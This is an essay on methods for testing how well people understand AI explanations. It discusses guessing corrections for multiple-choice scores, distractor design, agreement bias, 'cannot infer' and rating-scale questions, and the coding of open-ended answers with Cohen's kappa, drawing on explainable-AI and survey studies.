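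With invented values of β = 0.5, δ = 0.1, λ = 3 and α = 1.5, blocking an honest $100 purchase costs $80 and approving a fraudulent one costs $150. A mistake on a $1,000 purchase costs ten times as much. An explanation could therefore reduce the number of mistakes and still lose the shop money.

Because the researchers changed so much at once, they can't tell which change removed the apparent benefit, and three analysts are too few to represent the profession. But Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, in their later fraud study with 37 analysts, also found no gain in accuracy from explanations.

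### Success without understanding

Some researchers ask people whether they understand instead of measuring their performance. *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) measured both performance and how well people felt they understood. It tested explanations for an optimiser, a program that searches for good machine settings. The optimiser's real users would be engineers, but the 213 participants came from Prolific and adjusted a virtual egg cooker.

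The cooker had six settings, such as the egg's mass and starting temperature, and participants could adjust four or five of them. They had up to five attempts to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg from the optimiser's slightly wrong suggestions. Everyone cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text. The explanations named the settings to leave alone and gave a range for the others.

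With explanations, the share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. Agreement with the statement "I was able to understand how the egg cooking machine works" rose from 3.12 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. The three formats did not differ significantly on either measure.

Participants' performance and their sense of understanding rose together, but neither shows that they understood the cooker. For an ostrich egg, one explanation told them to keep the yolk-to-white ratio between 0.6 and 0.7 (the full range was 0.4 to 1), the egg's temperature between 32 and 34 degrees (0 to 35), and the yolk's temperature between 61 and 62 degrees (60 to 90). This left about one in 3,000 of the possible combinations of these three settings. A participant could succeed by trying values within those ranges without knowing why they worked.

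Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have felt they understood because their eggs turned out well, and recommend objective tests of understanding. Practice may also have contributed, since participants always cooked the eggs with explanations second and no group cooked all six without explanations.

Researchers can separate the effect of a useful explanation from the effect of getting any explanation by also testing an empty one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) did this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with 189 Prolific participants, who chose the best age for invented people to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. During practice, a third received no explanations. Another third received empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 would bring the most money. The rest received reasons, such as that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger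 monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help.

| | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 years |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 years |
| Useful explanations | 2.52 years |

People given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given empty ones, but the two groups' satisfaction with the AI differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. People given useful explanations also earned significantly larger bonuses than people given none, but the difference in their errors was not quite significant.

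The satisfaction questions were poorly suited to finding a difference, because two of the three asked whether people had enjoyed the AI or working with it. Other questions, which asked whether the explanations had helped, did better, in that participants who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). But they answered after a test that had shown them their errors and bonuses, so, like the egg cookers, they may have been judging their own success. Their ratings of helpfulness also did not differ significantly between useful and empty explanations.

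An earlier experiment by the same researchers produced a similar pattern with chess puzzles. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports that Mechanical Turk workers scored higher on test puzzles after useful explanations than after empty ones, but again their satisfaction did not differ significantly. Only about 30 people per group answered the survey, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

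Measures of actual and perceived understanding sometimes agree. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that make recommendations to groups, explanations had no significant effect on either. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both, because comparing them shows whether people are overconfident or underconfident about an AI system.

### Checking the ranking directly

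The most direct test of the argument is to give the same explanations to people doing the simplified task and to intended users doing the real one, then compare how the two groups rank them. Such evidence is still scarce. Nava Tintarev, who spoke at the seminar Stumpf and colleagues describe, said the field has few replications of any kind.

A test with only two explanations gives little evidence, because unrelated rankings would agree half the time. With four, they would match exactly only one time in 24. The bank could therefore learn more by testing four, provided enough officers try each one to rank them reliably. It would also need the same measure for both groups, such as how often people catch the classifier's mistakes.

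## Multiple-choice, forced-choice and rating questions

Two teams testing the same explanation with the same task can get different scores if they give people different answers to choose from. In a forced choice, participants have to pick an option, usually one of two. A multiple-choice question offers more options, which may include "not sure" or "none of the above". On a rating scale, participants indicate a degree, such as how much they agree from 1 to 5, and there is usually no right answer.

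Large studies use these closed formats because people answer quickly and a program can mark the answers. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, studied how covering part of a photograph changes the activity of one unit in an image-recognition network. Offering participants two covered versions of each photograph, instead of letting them decide which part to cover, made a larger study possible. Participants took about 4 to 9 seconds per answer.

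Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 two-option answers from over 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers in a larger follow-up, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in one network would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, or about 12 cents an answer.

Every study that uses closed answers can report the percentage correct, but the same percentage can reflect very different amounts of knowledge, so these scores may not be comparable across studies.

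### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a share g of participants know the answer and the rest guess at random among k options. The guessers are right 1/k of the time, so:

observed score = g + (1 − g)/k

Solving for g gives the share who know:

g = (k × observed score − 1) / (k − 1)

If 75% of answers are correct with two options, g is 50%. With four options, the same people would score 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5%. Someone comparing the two scores might think that people understood the explanation better in the two-option test, although half of them know the answer in both cases.

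Guessing also makes improvements look smaller. If the loan chart raises g from 50% to 60%, the score rises by 5 points with two options (from 75% to 80%) and by 7.5 points with four (from 62.5% to 70%). Detecting that rise with one question per person would take about 1,090 people per group with two options and 620 with four. A gain of 8 points on two-option simulation questions therefore represents more learning than a gain of 10 points on four-option ones.

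In *The effect of the number of distractors*, Jonsdottir, Jonmundsson and colleagues (2021) fitted this model to over 63,000 answers from 271 students on a statistics course. Each question had one to seven wrong options. Assuming that students who knew the subject were always right, they estimated that 17.3% were guessing.

| Number of options | Students' score | Score under the guessing model |
|---|---|---|
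| 2 | 91% | 91% |
| 3 | 91% | 88% |
| 4 | 89% | 87% |
| 5 | 87% | 86% |
| 6 | 85% | 86% |
| 7 | 83% | 85% |
| 8 | 83% | 85% |

The model's predictions are never off by more than 3 points, but it gets the pattern wrong. It predicts the largest drop between two and three options, where the students' scores didn't fall at all. The scores then fell as the number of options rose from three to seven, although an extra option makes little difference to someone who is already guessing among five or six. The researchers drew the wrong options at random from a pool, so perhaps a longer list was more likely to include one that tempted students who half knew the subject.

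### When guesses aren't random

People who don't know the answer can often rule out some of the options. Suppose half of the participants know the answer to a four-option question, and the others can eliminate two options and guess between the remaining two. The score is 75%, and the formula for four options gives an estimate of 67% for the share who know the answer.

The formula can also give impossible results. Before seeing explanations, Hong and Roth's participants scored 36% on questions with a changed premise, which implies that −28% of them knew the answer. A score well below chance means that people share a mistaken belief rather than guessing, in this case that the model would repeat its first answer.

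The two-option image studies show that people can beat the 50% chance rate without seeing an explanation. Judy Borowski and colleagues developed the task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants looked at images that strongly activate a unit, chose which of two new photographs would also activate it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. In the 2021 study, where the options were two covered versions of one photograph, people who saw no explanation were right 60% of the time, compared with about 67% for those who saw one, whichever type they saw.

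If Zimmermann and colleagues had assumed a starting point of 50%, they would have credited the explanations with 17 percentage points instead of 7. They also found that simply choosing the version in which the main object is still visible scores 63% without any explanation. In a pilot study of a similar task, which *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes, participants got 83% right without an explanation, so even a perfect one could have added only 17 points.

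Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested the starting point of the 2023 study. In the original task, participants saw the images that activate a unit most and those that activate it least. Colin's team replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the network ViT-B/32. They could use the least activating images to work out what the unit did not respond to and eliminate one of the photographs.

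In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, so ResNet-50 seemed easier to understand. Colin and colleagues subtract the new starting points, which leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But subtraction ignores the fact that ResNet-50 started higher and had less room to improve. Putting the measured starting points into the guessing model in place of 1/k gives:

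- ResNet-50: (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 57.5%
- ViT-B/32: (0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 56.9%

By this calculation, the two networks are tied. The control experiment is good evidence against ResNet-50's original lead, but not good evidence that ViT-B/32 is ahead.

Colin's team then dropped the options. In their new task, people click on the part of an image where they expect a feature of the network to be active. A click on a spot with average activity scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance, but random clicks would not usually average 0.5. If 70% of the image has below-average activity, clicks there score 0.25 on average and clicks elsewhere 0.75, so random clicks would average 0.40.

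### How wrong options set the difficulty

The bank could ask participants which change would get the refused applicant her loan. Suppose halving her debt halves its weight and doubling her income doubles its weight. The right answer is doing both, because the sum becomes 0.4 − 0.25 − 0.1, or +0.05.

In an easy version of the question, the wrong options are that she takes on more debt, loses her job or changes her email address. Almost anyone would get this right without the chart. A hard version keeps the question and the right answer but changes the other options:

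| Option | New sum | Who might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| She pays off half her debt and doubles her income | +0.05 | Someone who adds up the weights |
| She pays off half her debt and stays in her job until its weight reaches zero | −0.05 | Someone who thinks it is enough to improve both negative weights |
| She doubles her income and stays in her job until its weight reaches zero | −0.10 | Someone who overlooks the size of the debt |
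| She pays off three quarters of her debt | −0.025 | Someone who looks only at the largest weight |

All of these changes would help her, so participants can't identify the right one by common sense. The simulation gain would be close to zero in the easy version, because people do well without the chart, but could be very large in the hard version. The hard version also tests arithmetic, so a participant might understand the chart and still get the answer wrong.

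Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed this effect by changing only the two photographs that people chose between. When one photograph activated the unit most and the other least, people who saw real photographs as explanations chose correctly about 80% of the time. With slightly less extreme options, scores fell sharply, and they fell almost to chance when the explanations were computer-generated images. A figure such as "80% interpretable" therefore depends on the choice of options as well as on the network.

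Wrong options that nobody chooses make a question easier than it looks. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a common guideline that each wrong option should attract at least about 5% of test-takers, unless more than 90% get the question right. In *BERT-based distractor generation for Swedish reading comprehension questions using a small-scale dataset* (2021), a language model wrote three wrong options for each of 102 questions, and 39% of these options attracted fewer than 5% of test-takers. All three wrong options reached 5% in only a third of the questions. For the rest, the usual correction for guessing among four options would overstate how many people knew the answer.

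The wrong options people choose can be more informative than the score. If most mistakes in the hard loan question fall on the second option, many participants probably think that improving the negative weights is enough, so the bank could add the total to the chart. An even spread suggests guessing but doesn't prove it. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) points out that several equally attractive options could each appeal to people with different partial knowledge.

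Offering "all of the above" or "none of the above" also changes the score. Jonsdottir and colleagues compared four-option questions with and without one of these as the last option. Students got 89% right when neither appeared. With "all of the above", they got 79% right when it was the correct answer and 88% when it was a wrong one, perhaps because they could dismiss it after spotting one false statement. With "none of the above", they got 86% right when it was the correct answer and 82% when it was a wrong one.

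The order of the options affects scores if people who guess favour one position. Suppose half of the participants know the answer to a four-option question, and the others choose the first option 40% of the time. If the right answer always comes first, the score is 70%, compared with 62.5% if the guesses were spread evenly. Shuffling the options separately for each participant removes this advantage on average. Munduku and Negre (2026) shuffled options this way in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, which tested how well 122 people understood explanations of recommendations for things such as a concert or an exhibition. They kept a fixed order only where the options were numbers or times that formed a natural sequence.

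### A tendency to agree

A question that asks people to accept or reject a single prediction has a different weakness. *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations; Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared this format with a four-option question across 19 studies, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers. It tested four explanation methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet highlight parts of a photograph, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of it to typical patches from earlier photographs.

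In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and chose the correct one. The researchers used bird species and left out their names so that people had to rely on the explanations. Without explanations, the four options would have been identical, so chance accuracy was 25%.

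| | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Chose correctly from four when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People accepted most predictions, whether correct or not, so testing only correct predictions would have made Grad-CAM look more effective. Participants who saw its explanations correctly judged 72.4% of the correct predictions, but only 52.6% of an equal mix of correct and wrong ones.

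Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people look for reasons to believe what the explanation supports. The figures would look the same if people tend to say yes to any question. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking half of the participants whether the prediction is wrong. If those participants still mostly said yes, the wording of the question would be the cause.

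The format also changed which method looked best. Grad-CAM had one of the smallest gaps between accepted correct and accepted wrong predictions, but the highest score in the four-option task, perhaps partly because people could often identify the model's top prediction. When Kim's team asked them to identify it, they did so 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. Choosing the model's top prediction gives the correct answer whenever the model is right. When the model was wrong, people using Grad-CAM found the correct prediction only 26.4% of the time, barely above chance. The 71.2% is therefore poor evidence that Grad-CAM helps people catch mistakes.

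### "Cannot infer" and "not sure"

When the only options are "true" and "false", participants can't say that an explanation leaves a statement open, so researchers can't tell whether they read too much into it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, added a third option, "cannot infer from the explanation". Their 200 Prolific participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four types of explanation for a model that predicts the risk of chronic disease. For each type, they judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open.

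One explanation was a chart of how important each measurement, such as glucose or body mass index, was to the model overall. The chart showed the size of each measurement's effect but not its direction, so participants could tell from it whether glucose was the most important, but not whether a higher body mass index raised the predicted risk. Many participants still gave a definite answer to the question about body mass index.

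| Type of explanation | Correct on settled statements | Correct on open statements |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of how two measurements change the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a formula or tree | 50% | about 27% |

(The three approximate figures follow from the study's regression results.)

Random guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time. Participants scored below that on the open statements for every explanation type except the counterfactual, so they were drawing conclusions that the explanations did not support. A test with only settled statements would have made the chart and the map look like the best explanations by far. Participants also rated these two the easiest to understand.

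"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it only 1.9 times on average. The figures imply that they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. People who wrongly drew a conclusion from the importance chart were more confident than those who saw its limits.

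Xuan and colleagues found no sign that participants simply preferred to agree, because scores were about the same on true and false statements. But participants may have avoided "cannot infer" because they expected most test questions to have a definite answer. Each type of explanation also had its own statements, so harder wording could account for some of the differences between types.

Participants who choose "cannot infer" are making a claim about the explanation, which can be right or wrong, while those who choose "not sure" are only reporting their own uncertainty and can skip the guess. A "not sure" option can therefore make scores rise even when an explanation hasn't helped. Suppose half of the participants know the answer to a two-option question, with or without the loan chart. Without the chart, half of the others choose "not sure" and the rest guess, for a score of 62.5%. If the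 chart makes everyone confident enough to guess, the score rises to 75%, although nobody has learned anything. This is a realistic risk, because several of the studies above found that explanations raise people's confidence more than their accuracy.

Subtracting a penalty for wrong answers solves the problem if the guesses are random:

corrected score = share right − share wrong / (k − 1)

Here k doesn't count "not sure". Without the chart, 62.5% of answers are right and 12.5% wrong. With the chart, 75% are right and 25% wrong. Both give 50%. Researchers who include a "not sure" option should at least report how often people chose it.

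### Rating scales

Ratings have no chance level to correct for, but one person's 4 may be another's 3, particularly when the question is vague. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) makes this criticism of HIVE, whose participants had to give fine-grained ratings of several qualities.

A scale with fewer points is easier to use but can hide differences. Before their main study, Munduku and Negre asked twelve people to rate the clarity of the explanations on a three-point scale. All twelve gave the highest mark, for an average of 3.00, so a clearer version could not have scored higher.

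The timing of a question can also change the answer. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of a method from 1 to 5 at three points. The average was 3.7 after an introduction and 3.8 after the task, then fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores.

Some people agree with any statement on an agreement scale. Researchers can estimate how many by asking about opposites. Suppose 20% of participants agree with everything, and the others are split evenly between finding the loan chart clear and finding it confusing. Then 60% will agree that the chart is clear, and 60% that it is confusing. These add up to 120%, and the excess over 100% is the share who agree with everything. This calculation assumes that nobody gives a neutral answer or disagrees with both statements. In practice, researchers often mix positive and negative statements so that the effect partly cancels out.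 Munduku and Negre, for example, asked people whether they had understood an explanation and whether it had taken a lot of mental effort.

### Scoring by the cost of a mistake

In the hard loan question, paying off three quarters of the debt misses approval by 0.025, while the option that leaves the debt untouched misses by 0.10. Someone who chooses the first has come closer to understanding the classifier, but right-or-wrong scoring gives both answers zero.

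Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, used a measure that gives credit for near misses. Their 69 participants watched an AI play an expanded version of noughts and crosses and predicted its next move 17 times. The AI gave each square a score, equal to its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The error of a prediction is:

error = | score of the square the AI chose − score of the square the participant predicted |

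If the AI chose a square with a 60% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing, that square's score is 40. A participant who predicted a square with a score of 35 has an error of 5, and one who predicted a square with a score of −30 has an error of 70. If another square has the same score as the AI's choice, predicting it also gives an error of zero, which is fair because the AI's choice between the two is arbitrary.

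The researchers compared an original set of explanations with a revised one. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the groups on only one of the 17 moves, while the new measure showed a difference on six. Judging from participants' comments, the likely cause was a display of the AI's five best options for its previous move, which only the revised version included. The display helped on three of the six moves, when the game was continuing much as before. On the other three, the game had just changed direction, and people relied on the outdated list. An average over all 17 moves could have hidden both effects.

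The new measure's advantage may be smaller than the count suggests. Hamid and colleagues judged most of the differences by eye from box plots, which suit graded errors but not right-or-wrong answers. If 55% of one group and 70% of the other answer correctly, the two box plots look identical. Comparing the percentages might have revealed more than one difference.

The measure also has no fixed chance level. A random guess produces a small error when most squares are about equally good and a large error when only one move avoids defeat. Researchers therefore need to calculate the average error of a random move for each position, or test a group that sees no explanations. This study had no such group. The method works only when the AI assigns a value to every option, as a game-playing program does.

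## Open-ended answers compared with multiple choice

Some people who see the loan chart might think the bank refused the applicant because of her age. If a multiple-choice question lists only debt, income and time in the job, they can't say so, and the researcher never finds out about the mistake. An open-ended question lets them write it down, but someone has to decide what each answer means before counting it.

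### Turning written answers into data

Researchers call this work coding. For the question "Why did the classifier refuse this applicant?", it might go like this:

1. A researcher reads some of the answers and drafts a codebook, which is a list of categories with a rule and an example for each. One category might be "weighs the features against each other", for answers that also mention something in the applicant's favour.
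2. Two coders independently sort a small batch of answers into the categories. They compare their results and rewrite any rule that they understood differently.
3. They code the remaining answers without consulting each other and, if possible, without knowing which participants saw the chart.
4. The researcher calculates how often the coders agreed and settles the cases where they didn't.

Coding open-ended answers usually produces a table of categories with percentages, which can change considerably with a different codebook. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of personalised AI scenarios about distant risks, includes such a table for answers about satellite cybersecurity. "Rehearsing what I would do" is the second most common theme, at 23.1%. Two smaller themes, "Everyday dependencies made it concrete" (13.2%) and "Recognizing personal reliance" (10.7%), both concern how much of daily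 life depends on satellites. If each answer had only one theme, combining these two would have put them second, at 23.9%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if most answers belong in the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would match if each kept their own total for each category but assigned answers to the categories at random. Suppose Ana and Ben read 100 answers to the loan question and decide whether each one weighs the features against each other.

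| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Ana: no | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. By chance, they would both say "yes" 0.52 × 0.48 of the time and both say "no" 0.48 × 0.52 of the time, a total of about 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

Now suppose few answers belong in the category. Ana and Ben both say "yes" to 5 answers and "no" to 75, and each says "yes" to another 10 that the other rejects. They still agree on 80 answers, but the expected agreement is 0.15² + 0.85², or 0.745, so kappa falls to 0.22. They agree on only 5 of the 25 answers that at least one of them puts in the category. Fleiss's kappa, which Oikarinen and colleagues used for their image labels, applies the same idea to more than two raters.

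Kappa measures agreement between coders, so it can be high even when both are wrong. If Ana and Ben both think that "she owes too much for what she earns" mentions debt but not income, they will miscode every such answer in the same way.

Some papers report only raw agreement. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, had two evaluators mark written descriptions of a model as right or wrong. Each of 47 participants wrote two descriptions, and the evaluators agreed on 84 of the 94 (89.36%). They marked about half as right, so kappa would be about 0.79 if both evaluators were equally strict.

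The researchers then left out the ten disputed descriptions. This takes the least work of any way to settle disagreements, but it tends to remove half-right answers, so people's understanding looks more clear-cut than it was. Coders can instead discuss each case until they agree, though the more senior or more stubborn one may usually win. A third coder can also cast the deciding vote, which takes more work but keeps every answer. With either method, researchers should calculate kappa from the original codes, because codes settled by discussion will always match.

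### The cost of coding and the errors it adds

In the earlier example of a study with 200 crowd workers, two people spent a combined 20 hours scoring three short answers from each worker. At $25 an hour, that adds $500 to a bill of about $1,030, not counting the time spent writing the codebook, practising and settling disputes.

Participants also take longer to write an answer than to choose one. In the study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people took an average of 28 seconds to answer a true-or-false question about one kind of model and 113 seconds to write a correct description. For another kind of model, the times were 36 and 397 seconds. At $12 an hour, a correct description for the second kind would cost $1.32 in pay, compared with 12 cents for a true-or-false answer.

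Coding mistakes make real differences look smaller. Suppose the loan chart raises the share of participants who understand the refusal from 50% to 70%, but the coders mark 10% of correct answers as wrong and 10% of wrong answers as correct. The measured share without the chart is still 50%. With the chart it is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 66%, so a gain of 20 points looks like 16. The bank would need about 60% more participants to detect it.

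Coders can also create a false difference if they know which participants saw the chart and score those participants' vague answers more generously. Researchers can't always hide this information from coders. Lakkaraju and colleagues' evaluators had to compare each description with the model's rules, so they must have known which kind of model it described.

### What a list of options does to opinions

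Survey researchers have compared the two formats for decades. In 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published experiments in which some people chose what they would most prefer in a job from a list of five options, and others answered in their own words. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, give the results:

| Most preferred in a job | Chose it from the list | Gave it in their own words |
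|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% (coded as "stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% (coded as "opportunity for promotion") |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours and lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, or liking the job | not on the list | 17.0% |
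| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not on the list | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | not on the list | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the five options, but only 1% of the people given the list gave an answer that wasn't on it. People who would have said "enjoyable work" or "liking the job" probably chose accomplishment as the closest option. A researcher who saw only the closed results would have had no sign that the list left out so many answers.

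Schuman and Presser then ran two more experiments with a new list of options that drew on the open answers. The list covered only 58% of the open answers, and the two formats still produced different percentages for the options they had in common. Better options therefore only partly solve the problem.

The format also changed the differences between groups. With the first list, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference. A team that compares what loan officers and lay people want from an explanation might also find a difference in only one format.

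A list of answers can produce opinions that people didn't have before. Kalton and Schuman describe a test in which 30% of people gave a view on proposed laws that few of them could have known about. When the researchers offered "no opinion" as an option, the share fell to 10% or less.

None of this proves that open answers are better. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that well-designed closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately. Schaeffer and Presser note that research on some design choices, such as using a checklist instead of an open question, shows that results differ but not which are best. Opinions are hard to check because there is no outside record of, for example, what someone really wants from a job.

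Researchers who test explanations can sometimes check which format gets more accurate answers. If they ask what the classifier will do with an applicant, they can run the classifier and compare. Like the survey researchers, they have no such check when they ask which explanation people would like.

### Which explanation people want

Riveiro and Thill (2022) compared the two formats directly in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*. Participants read scenarios in which an AI system classified texts, sometimes as a user would expect and sometimes not. One group chose the explanation they would prefer from a list, and another described it in their own words.

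The study grew out of a theory that the explanation people want depends on what they expected. If a classifier labels a football report as "sport", a reader who wants any explanation may want a factual one, which identifies what in the text led to that label. If it labels the report as "politics", the reader may want a counterfactual explanation of what would have produced "sport". According to Riveiro's lecture slides, *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (2024), earlier work by the pair supported the first idea but not the second. The pair therefore asked people what they wanted when a system surprised them.

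When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation, and those who wanted one preferred a factual explanation. "Nothing" is the quickest answer to write, so some participants who typed their answers may have written it to save effort. But choosing "no explanation" from a list takes as much effort as choosing any other option, so saving effort can't easily explain the result in both groups.

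When the output was unexpected, the results depended on the format. People who chose from the list disagreed more with one another. People who wrote their own answers slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's inner workings led to the output. For the football report, such an explanation might be that the classifier compares the words in a text with those in thousands of earlier articles.

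The list of options may explain much of this difference. Riveiro gives five for the multiple-choice study: factual, counterfactual, a hybrid of the two, other information, and no explanation. None is mechanistic, so people who wanted to know how the system worked had to choose "other information" or an option that didn't match what they wanted. The results could therefore miss the most popular preference.

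Suppose 40% of people want a mechanistic explanation, and 20% each want a factual one, a counterfactual one or none. A multiple-choice question gives them only five options: factual, counterfactual, hybrid, other and none. If those who want a mechanistic explanation spread evenly over the first four, the results are 30% factual, 30% counterfactual, 20% none, 10% hybrid and 10% other. These invented figures show how a list that omits the most popular answer can make people look more divided than they are.

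There are other possible explanations, including that the groups consisted of different people. The written study had 55 participants and the multiple-choice study apparently had 162, so a slight preference in the smaller group could be partly due to chance. With 55 people, a result of 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The way the open-ended answers were coded may also have contributed to the difference. An answer such as "I'd like to know how it came up with that" could be a request for the words that led to the label or for an account of the whole system. Coders who count every "how" as mechanistic would record more demand for mechanistic explanations than coders who require a mention of the system's workings. The best way to separate these possibilities would be to repeat the multiple-choice study with a mechanistic option and randomly assign people to a format.

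Riveiro and Thill conclude that published results may vary partly because they are sensitive to the exact set-up. This is plausible, because other researchers also offer short lists of options. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation for each of six scenes in smart environments such as an office. Their rankings could not capture any wish to know how the system worked in general. But the study first asked people whether they wanted an explanation at all, which keeps that question separate from the choice of type.

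Researchers can also watch what people do. In a study that Penn State describes, participants could request more information about an AI system's results. Researchers can record such requests without a list of types or any coding. Requests also take participants some effort, so they are better evidence that people really want more information. But a request doesn't show what kind of information the person wants.

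### Describing a model in words

Lakkaraju and colleagues used both open-ended and multiple-choice questions to test how well people understood a model that diagnoses diseases from facts about a patient. The model was written either as a decision set or as a decision list. A decision set is a collection of independent rules, such as "if the patient smokes, has a respiratory illness and is 50 or over, then lung cancer". A decision list puts its rules in order and joins them with "else if", so each rule applies only to patients the earlier rules did not cover.

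The 47 participants were students on a data mining course at Stanford who already knew how if-then rules work, so lay people would probably have done worse. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list and answered ten closed questions and two open-ended ones. The paper calls the closed questions multiple choice, but they had only two options, "true" and "false". Each closed question described part of a patient's record, and the student judged whether it was enough to be certain of a disease. For the open-ended questions, students described all the patients whom the model would diagnose with a given disease.

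| | Decision set | Decision list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 97% | 82% | 15 points |
| Written description | 81% | 17% | 64 points |

The decision list looks far worse in the written answers. The ten disputed descriptions are too few to account for this. Even if all ten came from the decision-list group and were right, only about a third of that group's descriptions would have been right.

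Both formats could be measuring the same understanding, with a larger gap in the written answers because a description requires several correct steps at once. Students could guess the true-or-false answers, and after correction for guessing, the scores are 94% for the decision set and 64% for the decision list, a gap of 30 points. A written description also had to get every relevant rule right, while a true-or-false question tested only one patient. Suppose a description has four parts, and the chance of getting each one right equals the corrected true-or-false score. The chance of getting all four right is then 0.94⁴, or 78%, for the decision set and 0.64⁴, or 17%, for the decision list. These figures are close to the real results, although four is a guess that happens to fit.

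The written answers showed how students misread decision lists, which a score of 82% on true-or-false questions would not have shown. In one of the paper's examples of a decision list, the first rule diagnoses lung cancer in older smokers with a respiratory illness, and the second diagnoses depression in anyone at risk of it. A correct description of the patients with depression has to exclude those who meet the first rule. Many students left out such exceptions and described each rule as if it stood alone. That reading is correct for a decision set, which helps explain why descriptions of decision sets scored so much higher.

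### Better answers or better understanding

Multiple-choice options can also help people answer correctly. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, built a tool that works out which program a user wants by asking multiple-choice questions. For example, it might ask whether a table with several entries per user should become one with a row per user, a row per user and date, or a row per original entry. Older tools instead show the user a particular input and ask for the correct output.

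The researchers tested both kinds of question on 18 computer science students. Each student read a description of what the program should do and then answered the tool's questions.

| Type of program | Correct with options | Correct when producing the output |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Restructuring data files | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Editing photographs | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching photographs | 92.3% | 57.8% |
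| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The paper describes the overall gain as 38%, which is relative to the lower score and equals 24 percentage points. If every question had four options, the most the tool offers, correcting for guessing would lower the multiple-choice score only to about 85%, so lucky guessing explains little of the gain.

Much of the rest of multiple choice's advantage may come from avoiding slips. When students had to write out a table, their most common mistake was to mistype or miscalculate a value. One wrote that an address had received two messages when it had received three. In a photograph search, students had to find a small, blurred bicycle partly hidden behind other objects, and one selected nothing while another selected the wrong objects. People who make such mistakes may still understand the program well.

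Seeing the options also helps people answer. Someone who sees "one row per user" next to "one row per user and date" learns that there is a choice to make, which they might have overlooked when filling in a table. This is an advantage for a tool that needs to find the right program, but in a test of understanding, the question would supply part of the knowledge it was meant to measure.

The study can't separate these effects because the two formats also asked different questions, one about a general description and the other about a particular case. It also didn't include free text in the usual sense, since students built tables and selected objects. To find out whether options improve understanding, researchers could ask one group a question with options and another group the same question without them, then give both groups a new question without options. If the group that had seen options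 did better on the new question, it would have learned something from them, whereas if both groups did equally well, the options would have helped only with the first answer.

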